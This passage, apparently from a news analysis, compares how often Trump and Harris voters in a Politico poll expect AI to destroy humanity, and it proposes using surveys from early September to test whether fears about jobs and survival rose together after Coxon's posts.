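The difference between the parties is modest. In the Politico poll, 60 per cent of Trump voters and 70 per cent of Kamala Harris's voters saw at least a moderate chance of AI destroying humanity, and the two groups were equally likely to be "almost certain" of it.

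Pollsters may still be able to get a cleaner test from surveys that were running between about 5 and 11 September, in which some people were interviewed before Coxon's posts and others afterwards. If the interviews were in roughly random order, the two groups should be alike in politics, anxiety and everything else except the news. Such a survey with questions on jobs, survival and the speed of AI progress would show whether the two fears moved together that week.
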